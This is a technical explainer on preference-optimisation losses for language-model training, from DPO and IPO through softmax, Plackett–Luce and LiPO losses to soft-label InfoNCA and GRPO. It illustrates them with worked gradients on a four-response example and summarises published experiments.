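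In the example, the four derivatives form a vector whose average squared length is 0.204 for a random pair and 0.093 for all pairs, so more than half of the random pair's figure is noise from the choice of pair. Leng and colleagues also found that gradients were smaller and steadier with all pairs when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model. They note that a gradient's size does not directly measure its variance, so this result is consistent with the proof but does not test it.

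Some developers skip the division by mn and write every pair into one large dataset, which gives more weight to groups that supply more pairs. Among groups of eight responses, one with four correct answers then counts more than twice as much as one with a single correct answer, and the average gradient no longer matches that of drawing one pair per group.

The proof covers only the noise from choosing a pair. The noise from sampling prompts and responses remains. It also compares the two losses per group rather than per hour of computation, although the all-pairs loss has to process every response in the group.

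It does not cover the best-against-worst pair. Once the rewards are known, that pair is fixed, so there is no random draw to average over and the gradient has a different mean. In the example, the mean is −0.119 for A and 0 for B, compared with −0.097 and −0.192 when all pairs are used. Neither mean is right by definition, so only experiments can show which trains the better policy. In experiments by Leng and colleagues, group losses had a smaller lead over the pairwise loss when it compared the best and worst responses than when it compared a random pair.

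### How far apart should a pair be?

The best-against-worst pair has the most reliable label, but its two responses become more extreme as the group grows. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs from up to 400 samples per prompt. They measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares its answers to a set of instructions with those of a baseline. Training on best-against-worst pairs gave a win rate of 45.2% with five samples per prompt and 42.0% with 400.

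They then kept the best of the 400 samples as the winner and varied the loser:

| Position of the loser in the rewards | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the loser at the point two standard deviations below the mean. In their results, the exact point seems to matter little, as long as the loser is neither the very worst sample nor close to the winner.

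Their explanation is that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of n rewards grows roughly as 2√(2 log n) standard deviations, and that a large enough gap saturates the sigmoid, so the gradient fades. This leaves out how a gap in rewards becomes a gap in implicit scores, which are the sigmoid's input in DPO. When training starts from the reference model, all implicit scores are zero, so every pair begins with a derivative of −0.5. The sigmoid saturates only once the policy has learned to separate the pair. The policy may learn this very quickly when the pair includes the worst of 400 samples, which could be obviously bad. The training loss was lowest for these pairs, which is consistent with this.

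*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that the literature gives conflicting advice, with some work maximising the quality gap and other work minimising the difference. It asks instead which losers would lead DPO to the desired policy. Suppose winners come independently from a distribution p_w and losers from p_l. Given two responses y and y′, the odds that y is the winner are p_w(y)p_l(y′) to p_w(y′)p_l(y). DPO is logistic regression, so it fits the logarithm of these odds, and the best score is

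u(y) = log(p_w(y)/p_l(y)) + constant.

If the winners come from the reference model and α = β, the scores match the rewards when p_l is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(−r(y)). For the example group, this means drawing the winner uniformly from all four responses and the loser with probabilities of 8% each for A and B, 22% for C and 61% for D. D is then the winner in 12% of the pairs of A and D, which is the rate that Bradley–Terry predicts for a reward gap of 2.

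Fixed labels never produce such reversals. If a response is always a winner or always a loser, p_w/p_l is infinite or zero, so DPO has no finite score to fit.

### Margins without a limit, and IPO

DPO keeps widening the gap in scores when the same response always wins. Using more pairs doesn't help, since A and B beat C and D in all four pairs. Azar and colleagues showed this problem with a toy policy that had three possible responses. They labelled each pair once, in a consistent order, and DPO moved all the probability to the top response. They suggest that training with a separate reward model is less prone to this because reward models underfit in practice, which keeps the differences between rewards finite.

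The push weakens as the score gap grows, and at a gap of 5 the derivative of the loss is only −0.007. But at β = 0.01, a score gap of 5 is a gap of 500 in log-probability ratios. Early stopping is an imprecise remedy because pairs move at different speeds. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that a stopping point early enough for pairs of similarly worded responses may leave pairs of more distinct responses underfitted.

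Azar and colleagues' own remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO). It replaces the reward in the original objective with the probability that a response beats a random opponent. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot produce an infinite gap. With two responses, the first always preferred, and opponents drawn evenly from the two, the first beats a random opponent 3/4 of the time: it always beats the second, and against itself the result is a coin toss. The second wins 1/4 of the time. The difference is 1/2, and the loss pulls the gap in scores towards it:

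L_IPO = (u_w − u_l − 1/2)²,

up to a constant factor. The winner's derivative is 2(u_w − u_l − 1/2), which changes sign once the gap exceeds 1/2. In log-probability ratios the target is 1/(2β), or 5 at β = 0.1, so the constant β controls the final policy again. If the reference model rates the two responses equally, the preferred one ends at 62% when β = 1 and at 99.3% when β = 0.1. DPO takes it to 100% in both cases.

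*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO reduces to ordinary linear regression with an exact solution when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from the normaliser.

Averaged over the example's four positive–negative pairs, the IPO derivatives are +1 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D. The loss pushes A down and D up because A's lead of 2 over D is four times the target. It reaches zero when A and B have the same score, 1/2 above both C and D. IPO never compares two positives, but it gives them equal scores by setting them the same distance above every negative. It also gives the bad response D the same score as the mediocre C.

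Other choices of pair call for other targets. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) trains on best-against-worst pairs to imitate best-of-K sampling, which generates K responses and returns the one with the highest reward. This procedure multiplies a response's reference probability by K · Q^(K−1), where Q is the share of the reference model's responses that it beats. The log-probability ratios of the best and worst of K samples therefore differ by (K−1) · (log Q_best − log Q_worst), which averages

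(K−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K−1)).

This gap is 1 for two samples, 5.5 for four and about 18 for eight. Using it as the target in the squared loss leaves no margin to tune. The loss still fixes only the gap between the two responses, so both can become less likely.

Wang and colleagues square the mean margin in the same way. With k samples per set, the squared average is too high in expectation by the variance of the average, so they subtract an estimate of that variance. The logistic version has no equally simple correction. However, the corrected squared loss has no minimum on a fixed group, because the policy can keep lowering it by spreading out the scores within a set without changing their average. It therefore seems better suited to fresh samples than to repeated passes over the same ones.

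### Using the size of a preference

IPO sets the same target for a slight preference as for a strong one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the logistic loss and shift it by an amount that depends on the rewards:

L_ODPO = −log σ(u_w − u_l − Δ),  with  Δ = c · f(r_w − r_l).

Here f is an increasing function and c sets the scale. Setting c = 0 gives DPO. This is the Rao–Kupper loss for a win, with a threshold that varies from pair to pair. The derivation is much the same, except that Amini and colleagues add Gumbel noise to each score rather than to the difference between scores.

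The choice of f matters most for near-ties. With c = 1, the winner's derivative when both scores are equal is:

| Reward gap | DPO | ODPO, raw gap | ODPO, log of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.73 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.88 | −0.67 |

With the logarithm of the reward gap g, the loss simplifies to log(1 + g · e^(−d)), where d is the score gap. A pair with almost equal rewards then has almost no effect, so a borderline split between positives and negatives does little harm. Using the raw gap instead gives near-ties slightly more weight than DPO does. Amini and colleagues removed exact ties when they built their pairs.

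The logarithm also worked better in their test on film reviews. It reached an average positivity of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while the raw gap reached that level only at about 1. Larger values of c brought higher rewards but moved the policy further from the starting model, much as a weaker KL penalty would. On summaries, ODPO won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with DPO across five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts, only the 62% result is distinguishable from chance. The right scale for the offset depends on the units of the reward, and they leave it to be chosen for each task.

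*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes Δ as a target margin, but training keeps widening the margin after it reaches Δ. For example, A already leads D by 2, which equals their reward gap, yet ODPO with the raw gap still gives A a derivative of −0.5. ODPO accounts for the strength of a preference, but its margins can still grow without limit.

A squared loss can do both if its target is the reward gap instead of IPO's 1/2. With α = β = 1, averaging over the four pairs gives derivatives of 0 for A, −1 for B and +0.5 for each of C and D. A's score stays the same and B's rises, which corrects the only score out of line with the KL-regularised optimum. But this loss treats the judge's rewards as exact, so any error in their size becomes an error in the policy's target.

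## Softmax losses for one winner or a full ranking

In a pairwise loss, the gradient that A's score gets from the comparison with C is the same whether or not D is in the group. A softmax makes the comparisons depend on one another. The four-way softmax with A as the winner also treated the equally good B as an opponent, which lowered B's score. The one-against-many loss avoids this by comparing a single positive with only the negatives.

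### One winner against several negatives

The loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which describes a judge who ranks a group by repeatedly picking a favourite. The judge first picks one response, each with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks from the rest in the same way until none is left. If r_(k) is the reward of the response in place k, the probability of a whole ranking is

P = Π_k exp(r_(k)) / [exp(r_(k)) + … + exp(r_(K))].

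For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A judge who only names a favourite gives no order for the rest. The probability that A comes first among A, C and D is therefore a sum over the rankings that begin with A:

P(A first) = P(A, C, D) + P(A, D, C).

A's softmax share is a factor in both terms. The other factors are the probability that C beats D and the probability that D beats C. These add up to one, so the two terms sum to A's share. The same holds for any number of negatives.

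Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, replace the rewards with implicit scores, and the normaliser Z cancels as it does in DPO. With w for the winner and j for each negative, the result is S-DPO:

L = log[1 + Σ_j exp(u_j − u_w)].

With one negative, it is the DPO loss. *STAIF* (2026) uses the same preference model to train models to follow complex instructions.

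Let s be the softmax shares among the winner and the negatives. The derivatives are

∂L/∂u_w = −(1 − s_w)
∂L/∂u_j = s_j = (1 − s_w) · exp(u_j) / Σ_k exp(u_k),

where the sum over k covers the negatives only. The factor 1 − s_w measures how far the winner is from certain victory, and the fraction divides that amount among the negatives in proportion to their exponentiated scores. With A as the winner, the derivatives are −0.335 for A, +0.245 for C and +0.090 for D. C's score is 1 higher than D's, so its push is e ≈ 2.7 times as strong.

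β controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between negatives. If one negative's log-probability ratio is 5 higher than another's, the loss pushes it down 148 times as strongly at β = 1 but only 1.6 times as strongly at β = 0.1. At the start of training, when all scores are usually zero, the loss pushes every negative down equally.

Chen, Tan and colleagues call the high-scoring negatives "hard" and describe them as the ones the model is most likely to recommend. That is accurate only if the reference model gives all responses about the same probability. A wrong answer whose probability has not changed during training has a score of zero, however likely it is, so a very likely one gets no more weight than an unlikely one.

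### A product of pairs is a different loss

Some work uses the word "listwise" for something else. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Preference Alignment Optimization for Tail Item Recommendation*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to several negatives by multiplying the winner's separate probabilities of beating each one. The negative logarithm of that product is a sum of ordinary DPO losses,

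Σ_j log[1 + exp(u_j − u_w)],

which is the all-pairs loss for a single positive, without the averaging.

The two formulas give different probabilities. If three responses are equally good, Plackett–Luce gives each a 1/3 chance of coming first. The product of pairwise probabilities gives each 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, for a total of only 3/4. The missing 1/4 is the probability of circular outcomes, such as A beating C, C beating D and D beating A, which are possible with independent comparisons but not in a ranking.

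Their gradients also differ, most clearly when one negative has a high score. In the lower half of the table, C's score is 3 instead of 0.

| Loss with A as the winner | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against many | −0.335 | +0.245 | +0.090 |
| Sum of pairs | −0.388 | +0.269 | +0.119 |
| One against many, C at 3 | −0.883 | +0.867 | +0.016 |
| Sum of pairs, C at 3 | −1.000 | +0.881 | +0.119 |

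D's derivative stays the same in the sum of pairs, but in the softmax C now accounts for nearly all of the push, and D's share falls to less than a fifth of what it was. The softmax also keeps the size of the winner's derivative from exceeding 1, however many negatives there are. With 15 negatives level with the winner, the derivative is −0.94, compared with −7.5 for the sum of pairs.

Li, Yang and colleagues maximise an upper bound on their product of pairwise probabilities instead of the product itself. The bound is the one-against-many probability, and it holds because (1 + x)(1 + y) is larger than 1 + x + y for positive x and y. No single pair loss can exceed the softmax loss, so the n pair losses add up to at most n times the softmax loss, and both go to zero together. Raising an upper bound usually gives no such guarantee about the quantity beneath it. Their final version also drops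 the reference model and puts plain probabilities, rather than their logarithms, into the exponentials.

### S-DPO on recommendations

Chen, Tan and colleagues tested S-DPO on a task with one right answer. Each prompt lists what a user has read, watched or listened to, along with a set of candidate items, and the language model must name the item the user chose next. They first fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then trained it for three epochs to rank the correct title above randomly drawn wrong ones. The table shows how often the model named the right item.

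| Training | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| DPO, three negatives | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

S-DPO beat the best earlier recommender by 11% to 47% in relative terms, but ordinary DPO with one negative already achieved most of that lead. The fair test of the softmax is against DPO on the same three negatives, where S-DPO gains 0.6, 3.2 and 0.3 percentage points. The language models' MovieLens scores are all multiples of 1/95, which suggests that the test set has 95 cases and that the largest gain, 3.2 points, is three extra correct answers.

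S-DPO showed no advantage over DPO in a later comparison. When Li, Yang and colleagues trained a small recommendation network on Amazon's beauty products, the right item was among the top ten 7.13% of the time with DPO and 7.06% with S-DPO. *Rank-GRPO* (2025) says that DPO variants for recommendation mostly suit choosing from a small candidate set. In its tests on conversational recommenders, which must produce a ranked list, these variants did worse than its own reinforcement learning method.

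S-DPO's accuracy on LastFM kept rising as the number of negatives grew from 1 to 15. Chen, Tan and colleagues also report that S-DPO needs less compute than K separate pairs, because it processes K + 1 responses (one winner and K negatives) instead of 2K. However, a pairwise loss on a whole group can make the same saving, since it can also process the winner only once.

### Choosing the negatives

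When there are too many negatives to process, importance sampling can estimate their weighted gradient from a sample. Let w_i be a negative's weight in the full gradient and q_i the probability of drawing it. Multiplying each drawn gradient by w_i/q_i makes the average over draws equal the full weighted sum, as long as every negative with nonzero weight can be drawn. With A as the winner, C and D carry 73% and 27% of the weight among the negatives. If each is drawn with probability 1/2, the multipliers are 1.46 for C and 0.54 for D. This corrects only how the weight is divided among the negatives. The factor 1 − s_w also depends on all of them and must be estimated separately.

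*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that read images. Its negatives are images rather than responses. The loss trains the model to make the same answer more likely given the right image than given any of three wrong ones.

To choose the wrong images, the method computes a vector for each candidate that represents how it differs from the right image, given the prompt. A sparse autoencoder, a network that summarises each vector with a few active features, then scores the candidates. Candidates score highest when the autoencoder reconstructs their vectors badly or when their vectors activate it strongly. A greedy search picks three high-scoring images that also differ from one another.

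This selection is deterministic, so there is no sampling probability q to divide by, and the guarantee of importance sampling does not apply. It is better understood as a rule for finding varied and difficult negatives, and it seems to work as one. The table shows the share of answers with hallucinated content on MMHal-Bench, a test of 96 questions about images.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
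|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 18.1% | 22.3% |
| DPO on text alone | 37.5% | 11.5% | 18.8% |
| Three random images | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Three selected images | 32.3% | 11.5% | 13.5% |

The random and selected images go into the same loss, and their results differ by only three to five questions per model. But selected images gave better results for all three models, both on these questions and in overall accuracy on HallusionBench, a second hallucination test. Random images gave mixed results compared with DPO on text alone, so adding negatives is not enough. Using more than three selected images did not help further, and using five lowered the HallusionBench results.

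Hard negatives are risky when the labels are unreliable. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* (2026) points out that a user may have liked an item they never clicked, and that such items often look like hard negatives. It therefore adds randomness when choosing negatives from the top-ranked candidates. In contrast, *Mult-DPO* (2026) drew new negatives every epoch, strongly favouring the items that the policy currently rated highest, and its test results improved.

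The softmax has the same weakness even without deliberate selection. If a judge wrongly labels a good response negative, the policy may well have given it a high score, and the loss then pushes it down harder than any of the truly bad responses in the group.

### Ranking the whole group

A judge who supplies a full ranking has made a series of choices, and the Plackett–Luce loss uses all of them. It takes the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability, with implicit scores in place of rewards:

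L = Σ_k [LSE(u_(k), …, u_(K)) − u_(k)],  for k from 1 to K − 1.

The loss for a full ranking is a series of softmax losses. The first is for picking the best response out of the whole group, the second is for picking the next best out of the rest, and so on until the last, which compares the bottom two. The original DPO paper derives this loss in an appendix but reports no experiments with it. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses it to train on ranked chains of video captions.

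In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) built PRO on the same series. PRO uses no reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. It also adds an NLL term, which directly raises the probability of the best response. They trained LLaMA-7B on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, first with the two original responses per prompt and then with a third from another model. A reward model not used in training scored the results from 0 to 100.

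| Method | Two responses | Third from Alpaca | Third from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best response | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |
| PRO, first softmax only | – | 58.1 | 67.8 |

A third response helped every method, and a good one helped much more, even when the model only imitated the best response. PRO scored higher than DPO in two of the three settings. Removing the comparison between the second and third responses lowered PRO's score by only 0.6 and 0.2 points (last row). In this experiment, almost all of PRO's benefit came from picking the winner rather than ranking the others.

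### How an arbitrary order lowers a good response

A Plackett–Luce ranking has no ties, so either A or B must come first. If the order is A, B, C, D, then A wins the first softmax and is removed, so the derivative of the loss with respect to A's score is 0.534 − 1 = −0.466. If the order is B, A, C, D, then A loses the first softmax to B, which contributes +0.534, and wins the second against C and D, which contributes −0.335. The total is +0.200, so training lowers A's score even though no response in the group is better.

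| Treatment of the tie | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D | −0.466 | −0.381 | +0.350 | +0.497 |
| Order B, A, C, D | +0.200 | −0.803 | +0.172 | +0.431 |
| Average of the two losses | −0.133 | −0.592 | +0.261 | +0.464 |
| Both in each other's denominator | +0.069 | −0.607 | +0.124 | +0.414 |
| Sum of the two probabilities | −0.221 | −0.536 | +0.285 | +0.473 |

Averaging the two losses removes the dependence on the order. The scores of both good responses now rise, and B's rises faster because it is lower. But the average still includes a comparison between A and B, which pulls their scores together, like a DPO pair with a 50% label. If A's score were above about 1.4 and the others stayed the same, the averaged loss would push A's score down again. As with tied pairs in DPO, the average describes training only if the tie-break is redrawn at random each time the group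 comes up.

The same problem arises in survival analysis, the study of how long patients survive or machines last. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) shows that the Plackett–Luce model has the same likelihood as the Cox model, a standard tool in that field. The response picked first corresponds to the earliest event. In the Cox formula as Nagpal writes it, tied items stay in each other's denominators. For the example, this replaces the first two softmax losses with −log s_A − log s_B, both over all four responses. A and B need no order, but each is now an opponent of the other, and A's derivative is still positive. Dividing these two terms by 2 gives a softmax loss with a soft target of one half each for A and B.

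The last row of the table adds the probabilities of the two orders before taking the logarithm, so the loss rewards only A and B filling the top two places, in either order. The connection with survival times explains why this works better. If each response has a random timer that goes off at an average rate of exp(u), the order in which the timers go off follows Plackett–Luce. Making A's timer faster can only raise the chance that A and B both go off before C and D, so the derivative for A is never positive. The drawback is that the number of orders grows quickly, from 2 for two tied responses to 40,320 for eight. *Mult-DPO* trains on an upper bound of a loss of this kind, and computes the exact loss only for examples with up to three positives.

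PRO partly remedies this by multiplying a lower-ranked response's score, at each step, by the gap between its reward and the winner's. The derivative shrinks by the same factor, so the loss lowers the score of a near-tied response only slightly and that of an exactly tied response not at all. In the experiments, removing this scaling had mixed effects, lowering the reward from 58.7 to 58.4 with Alpaca's responses and raising it from 68.0 to 68.4 with ChatGPT's. The scaling mattered much more without the NLL term. With both removed, the reward fell to 32.3 and 43.2, respectively.

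*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the Plackett–Luce loss but treats the observed ranking of a group as uncertain. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes extensions to other families of ranking models, including Mallows models, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central one.

### LiPO and weighted pairs

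*LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares these losses with those that search engines use, treating the prompt as a query and the responses as documents ranked by their implicit scores. Search research, under the name of learning to rank, had already tried most of the available losses. All-pairs DPO corresponds to the pairwise logistic loss, and the Plackett–Luce loss to ListMLE, which had performed poorly. Like any loss that uses only rankings, ListMLE forces an order on ties and ignores the size of the differences between labels.

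Their own choice, LiPO-λ, goes back to pairs and weights them:

L = Σ Δ_ij · log[1 + exp(u_j − u_i)],  over all pairs where i has the higher label,
Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|.

The gain G_i is 2^ψ − 1, where ψ is the response's label on a scale from 0 to 1. The discount D_i is log(1 + rank), where the rank comes from the policy's current scores, not from the labels. The weight is how much discounted cumulative gain would change if the two responses swapped places. Discounted cumulative gain is a standard measure of search quality that is higher when good items are near the top of a list.

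In the example, rescaled labels are 1 for A and B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. B and C have the same score, so suppose B ranks second and C third. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are:

| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in discount | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| A and D | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| B and C | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
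| C and D | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The tied pair, A and B, has zero weight, so an arbitrary ordering of the two cannot affect the loss. The derivatives are −0.147 for A, −0.092 for B, +0.109 for C and +0.129 for D. Both good responses rise, but A rises faster, although it is already ahead, because the discount gives more weight to pairs that involve the top rank. LiPO-λ therefore widens the gap between these two equally good responses, even though it never compares them directly. The all-pairs loss instead pushes B up about twice as hard as A. If C took second place instead of B, B's derivative under LiPO-λ would shrink to −0.057. This emphasis on the top rank suits a search page, where people read from the top, but is less obviously right for a policy that samples one response at a time.

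Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on summaries of forum posts and on helpful dialogues. They sampled eight responses per prompt, had an 11-billion-parameter model compare every pair, and used each response's average chance of winning as its label. Another language model, PaLM 2, then judged how often the trained model's output beat the dataset's reference text.

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogues |
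|---|---|---|
| All pairs (DPO) | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about one point either way, so the lead is clear for dialogues but uncertain for summaries. The Plackett–Luce loss did no better than the all-pairs loss on either task. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training with an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ led both losses by 1 to 2 points.

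Human raters preferred LiPO-λ more clearly. Given one summary from each method, they chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, against 19% for the all-pairs loss and 16% for Plackett–Luce. For dialogues, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. On a small dataset where people had ranked three responses per prompt, LiPO-λ beat the reference text in 27.1% of comparisons and the all-pairs loss beat it in 25.5%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 155.

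Liu and colleagues also replaced parts of the weight with constants. On both main tasks, the full weight did better than versions without the gain, the discount, or both. The discount therefore seems to help in practice, even though a policy does not show anyone a ranked list.

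## Softmax losses that match a reward distribution

The ranking losses use the judge's scores to order responses or weight comparisons. Both A and C may deserve some probability, but these losses don't specify how much more A should get. A soft-label loss instead uses the scores to give each response in the group a target share that grows with its reward, and training moves the policy's softmax shares towards those targets.

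### Guessing which response came from the best policy

InfoNCA, the soft-label loss of Chen, He and colleagues, starts from a guessing game. Someone draws one response from the optimal policy π* and K − 1 responses from the reference model, shuffles them, and asks which one came from π*. If it was response i, the probability of drawing this particular group is

π*(y_i) · Π_{j≠i} π_ref(y_j) = [π*(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)] · Π_j π_ref(y_j).

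The product on the right is the same for every i, so only the ratio in brackets matters. That ratio is exp(r_i/α)/Z, and Z is also the same for every i. Each position was equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

t_i = exp(r_i/α) / [exp(r_1/α) + … + exp(r_K/α)].

A player who knows the rewards can therefore answer without knowing any model's probabilities. The policy plays the same game with itself in the place of π*, and the same calculation turns its implicit scores into softmax shares s_i. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two answers:

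L = −Σ t_i · log s_i.

Strictly, the derivation also multiplies each group's loss by the sum of its exponentiated rewards divided by Z. Chen, He and colleagues estimate Z from the group itself, which makes this weight constant, and they argue that a larger group gives a better estimate. But the estimate has no effect on the ideal solution. For any group, the loss is lowest when every share equals its target, which requires

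u_i − u_j = (r_i − r_j)/α

for every pair. A policy whose scores all equal r/α plus a constant satisfies this in every group at once. The responses therefore don't have to come from the reference model, which is convenient for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where several models wrote them.

With two responses, the first target share is σ((r_1 − r_2)/α), and with d for the difference in scores the loss becomes

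L = −t_1 · log σ(d) − (1 − t_1) · log σ(−d).

This is conservative DPO with a label probability computed from the reward gap. As α approaches zero, the better response's label probability approaches 1 and the second term disappears, leaving the DPO loss. If the two rewards are equal, the label probability is 50% whatever α is.

For any α above zero, the score gap that minimises this loss is finite, so the loss doesn't widen margins forever as DPO does. Because the scores contain β, log(π/π_ref) at the optimum is r/(αβ) plus a constant, which is the same policy that a KL penalty of strength αβ would produce. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

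### The example at the start of training

Because the targets add up to one, the loss equals LSE(u_1, …, u_K) − Σ t_i · u_i. Its derivative with respect to u_i is s_i − t_i, the policy's share minus the target share, as Gupta and colleagues also derive. At the start of training all scores are equal and each response in the example has a share of 0.25. With α = 1:

| Response | Reward | Target share | Derivative at the start | Derivative at the current scores |
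|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.399 | −0.149 | +0.135 |
| B | 2 | 0.399 | −0.149 | −0.203 |
| C | 1 | 0.147 | +0.103 | +0.050 |
| D | 0 | 0.054 | +0.196 | +0.018 |

At the start, the loss pushes A and B up equally and pushes D down about twice as hard as C. The last column uses the scores from earlier in training. There, only B is below its target, so the loss pushes B up and the other three down, including A, which is as good as B. The next section covers that case.

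The loss starts at log 4 = 1.39 here, and its minimum is 1.17, the entropy of the target. A training curve that levels off well above zero may therefore indicate success.

The soft-label loss does not use a threshold to separate positives from negatives. In the earlier group with rewards of 2, 1.3, 1.2 and 0.5, splitting at the mean gave B and C opposite labels even though their rewards differed by only 0.1. At the start, the soft-label loss gives them derivatives of +0.021 and +0.043, so it barely moves either.

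### Choosing the reward temperature

The reward temperature decides how much of the target goes to responses below the best.

| α | A and B, each | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.147 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.204 | 0.124 |

A and B have the same target in every row, so no tie-break is needed. Chen, He and colleagues describe α as controlling the trade-off between diversity and optimality. A large α gives mediocre responses some of the target probability, while a small α gives nearly all of it to the best response, or to the best few if they tie.

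A small α also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge overrates a response by 0.5, the ratio of its target to each of the others rises by a factor of 1.6 at α = 1 and 148 at α = 0.1. The effect of α depends on the scale of the rewards, so ratings out of ten require an α ten times as large as the same ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### When a poor response rises

Suppose training has pushed the score of the worst response, D, too low, so that A and B have scores of 2, C has 1 and D has −2. D's share is now 0.008, well below its target of 0.054. The derivative of the loss with respect to D's score is −0.046, so a gradient descent step raises D's score and lowers the other three.

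*REFA* (2024) criticises InfoNCA because it can increase the probability of low-rated responses. This increase is intended, because the KL-regularised optimum gives every response some probability, and a policy that has pushed D below that level has moved further from the reference model than D's reward justifies. Lowering α brings D's target probability closer to zero, and at α = 0.5 it is already below 1%.

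The criticism is stronger for the form that *REFA* analyses, which has no reference model and uses log π(y) as the score, so the targets apply to the responses' actual probabilities. If D is a clumsy text whose log-probability is 30 below A's, a target with α = 1 sets the gap at only 2, and training must raise D's probability relative to A's by a factor of e²⁸. With a reference model, the same target only requires the ratio of D's probability to A's to fall by a factor of e² from its value under the reference model.

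In either form, the target depends only on differences in reward. Four bad responses rated 1, 1, 0 and 0 get the same targets as four excellent ones rated 9, 9, 8 and 8, so the loss raises the probability of the better two responses as strongly in the bad group as in the excellent one.

### Mixing targets from several criteria

λ-DPO, the method of *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, uses the same cross-entropy loss, but builds one target distribution per criterion and averages them with weights λ_k that add up to one:

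t_i = Σ_k λ_k · t_i^(k).

The derivative is again the policy's share minus the target share.

Averaging ratings before the softmax can favour a different response than averaging the targets after it. Take a response rated 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, another rated 1 and 3, and a third rated 2.3 on both. With equal weights and α = 1, averaging the ratings first gives the third response a target of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. Applying a softmax to each criterion and then averaging the targets gives the third response 0.30 and the others 0.35 each. Averaging targets favours responses that do best on one criterion, which may not suit a developer who wants answers that are both helpful and harmless.

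λ-DPO draws new weights during training, and the work describes this as a way for one model to learn many trade-offs and switch between them later. The formulas don't support that. The loss is linear in the target and the policy never receives λ as an input, so training on random weights has the same average gradient as training on their mean. To respond to λ at run time, the policy would need to see it, for instance in the prompt.

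The method beat DPO on average accuracy over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, for all four models tested. The gains ranged from 1.0 point for Qwen2 7B (60.5% to 61.5%) to 4.8 points for Llama 3 8B (58.4% to 63.3%). For Llama 3.2 1B, DPO reached 43.7%, a target built from helpfulness ratings alone reached 45.6%, and the full method reached 46.2%. Most of that model's gain therefore seems to come from using a target over the whole list, rather than from the mixing.

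### Group policy gradients as steps towards a softmax

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also works with groups. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual method, the current policy samples K responses, and each one gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

computed within the group. Training then moves the parameters along (1/K) · Σ A_i · ∇log π(y_i). The formula contains no pairs and no target.

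Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, show that a target is nevertheless implicit in it. They measure scores against the policy that sampled the group, v_i = log(π(y_i)/π_old(y_i)), and compute the softmax shares s from these. As the target they take the softmax of the advantages. The reverse KL divergence KL(s ‖ t), which averages log(s_i/t_i) over the policy's own shares, has the derivative

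s_i · [(v_i − A_i) − Σ_j s_j · (v_j − A_j)].

Just after sampling, every v_i is zero and every share is 1/K. The advantages add up to zero, so the sum vanishes and the derivative is −A_i/K. Gradient descent then takes the same step as GRPO, so GRPO's first update on a fresh group is also a step towards a softmax target.

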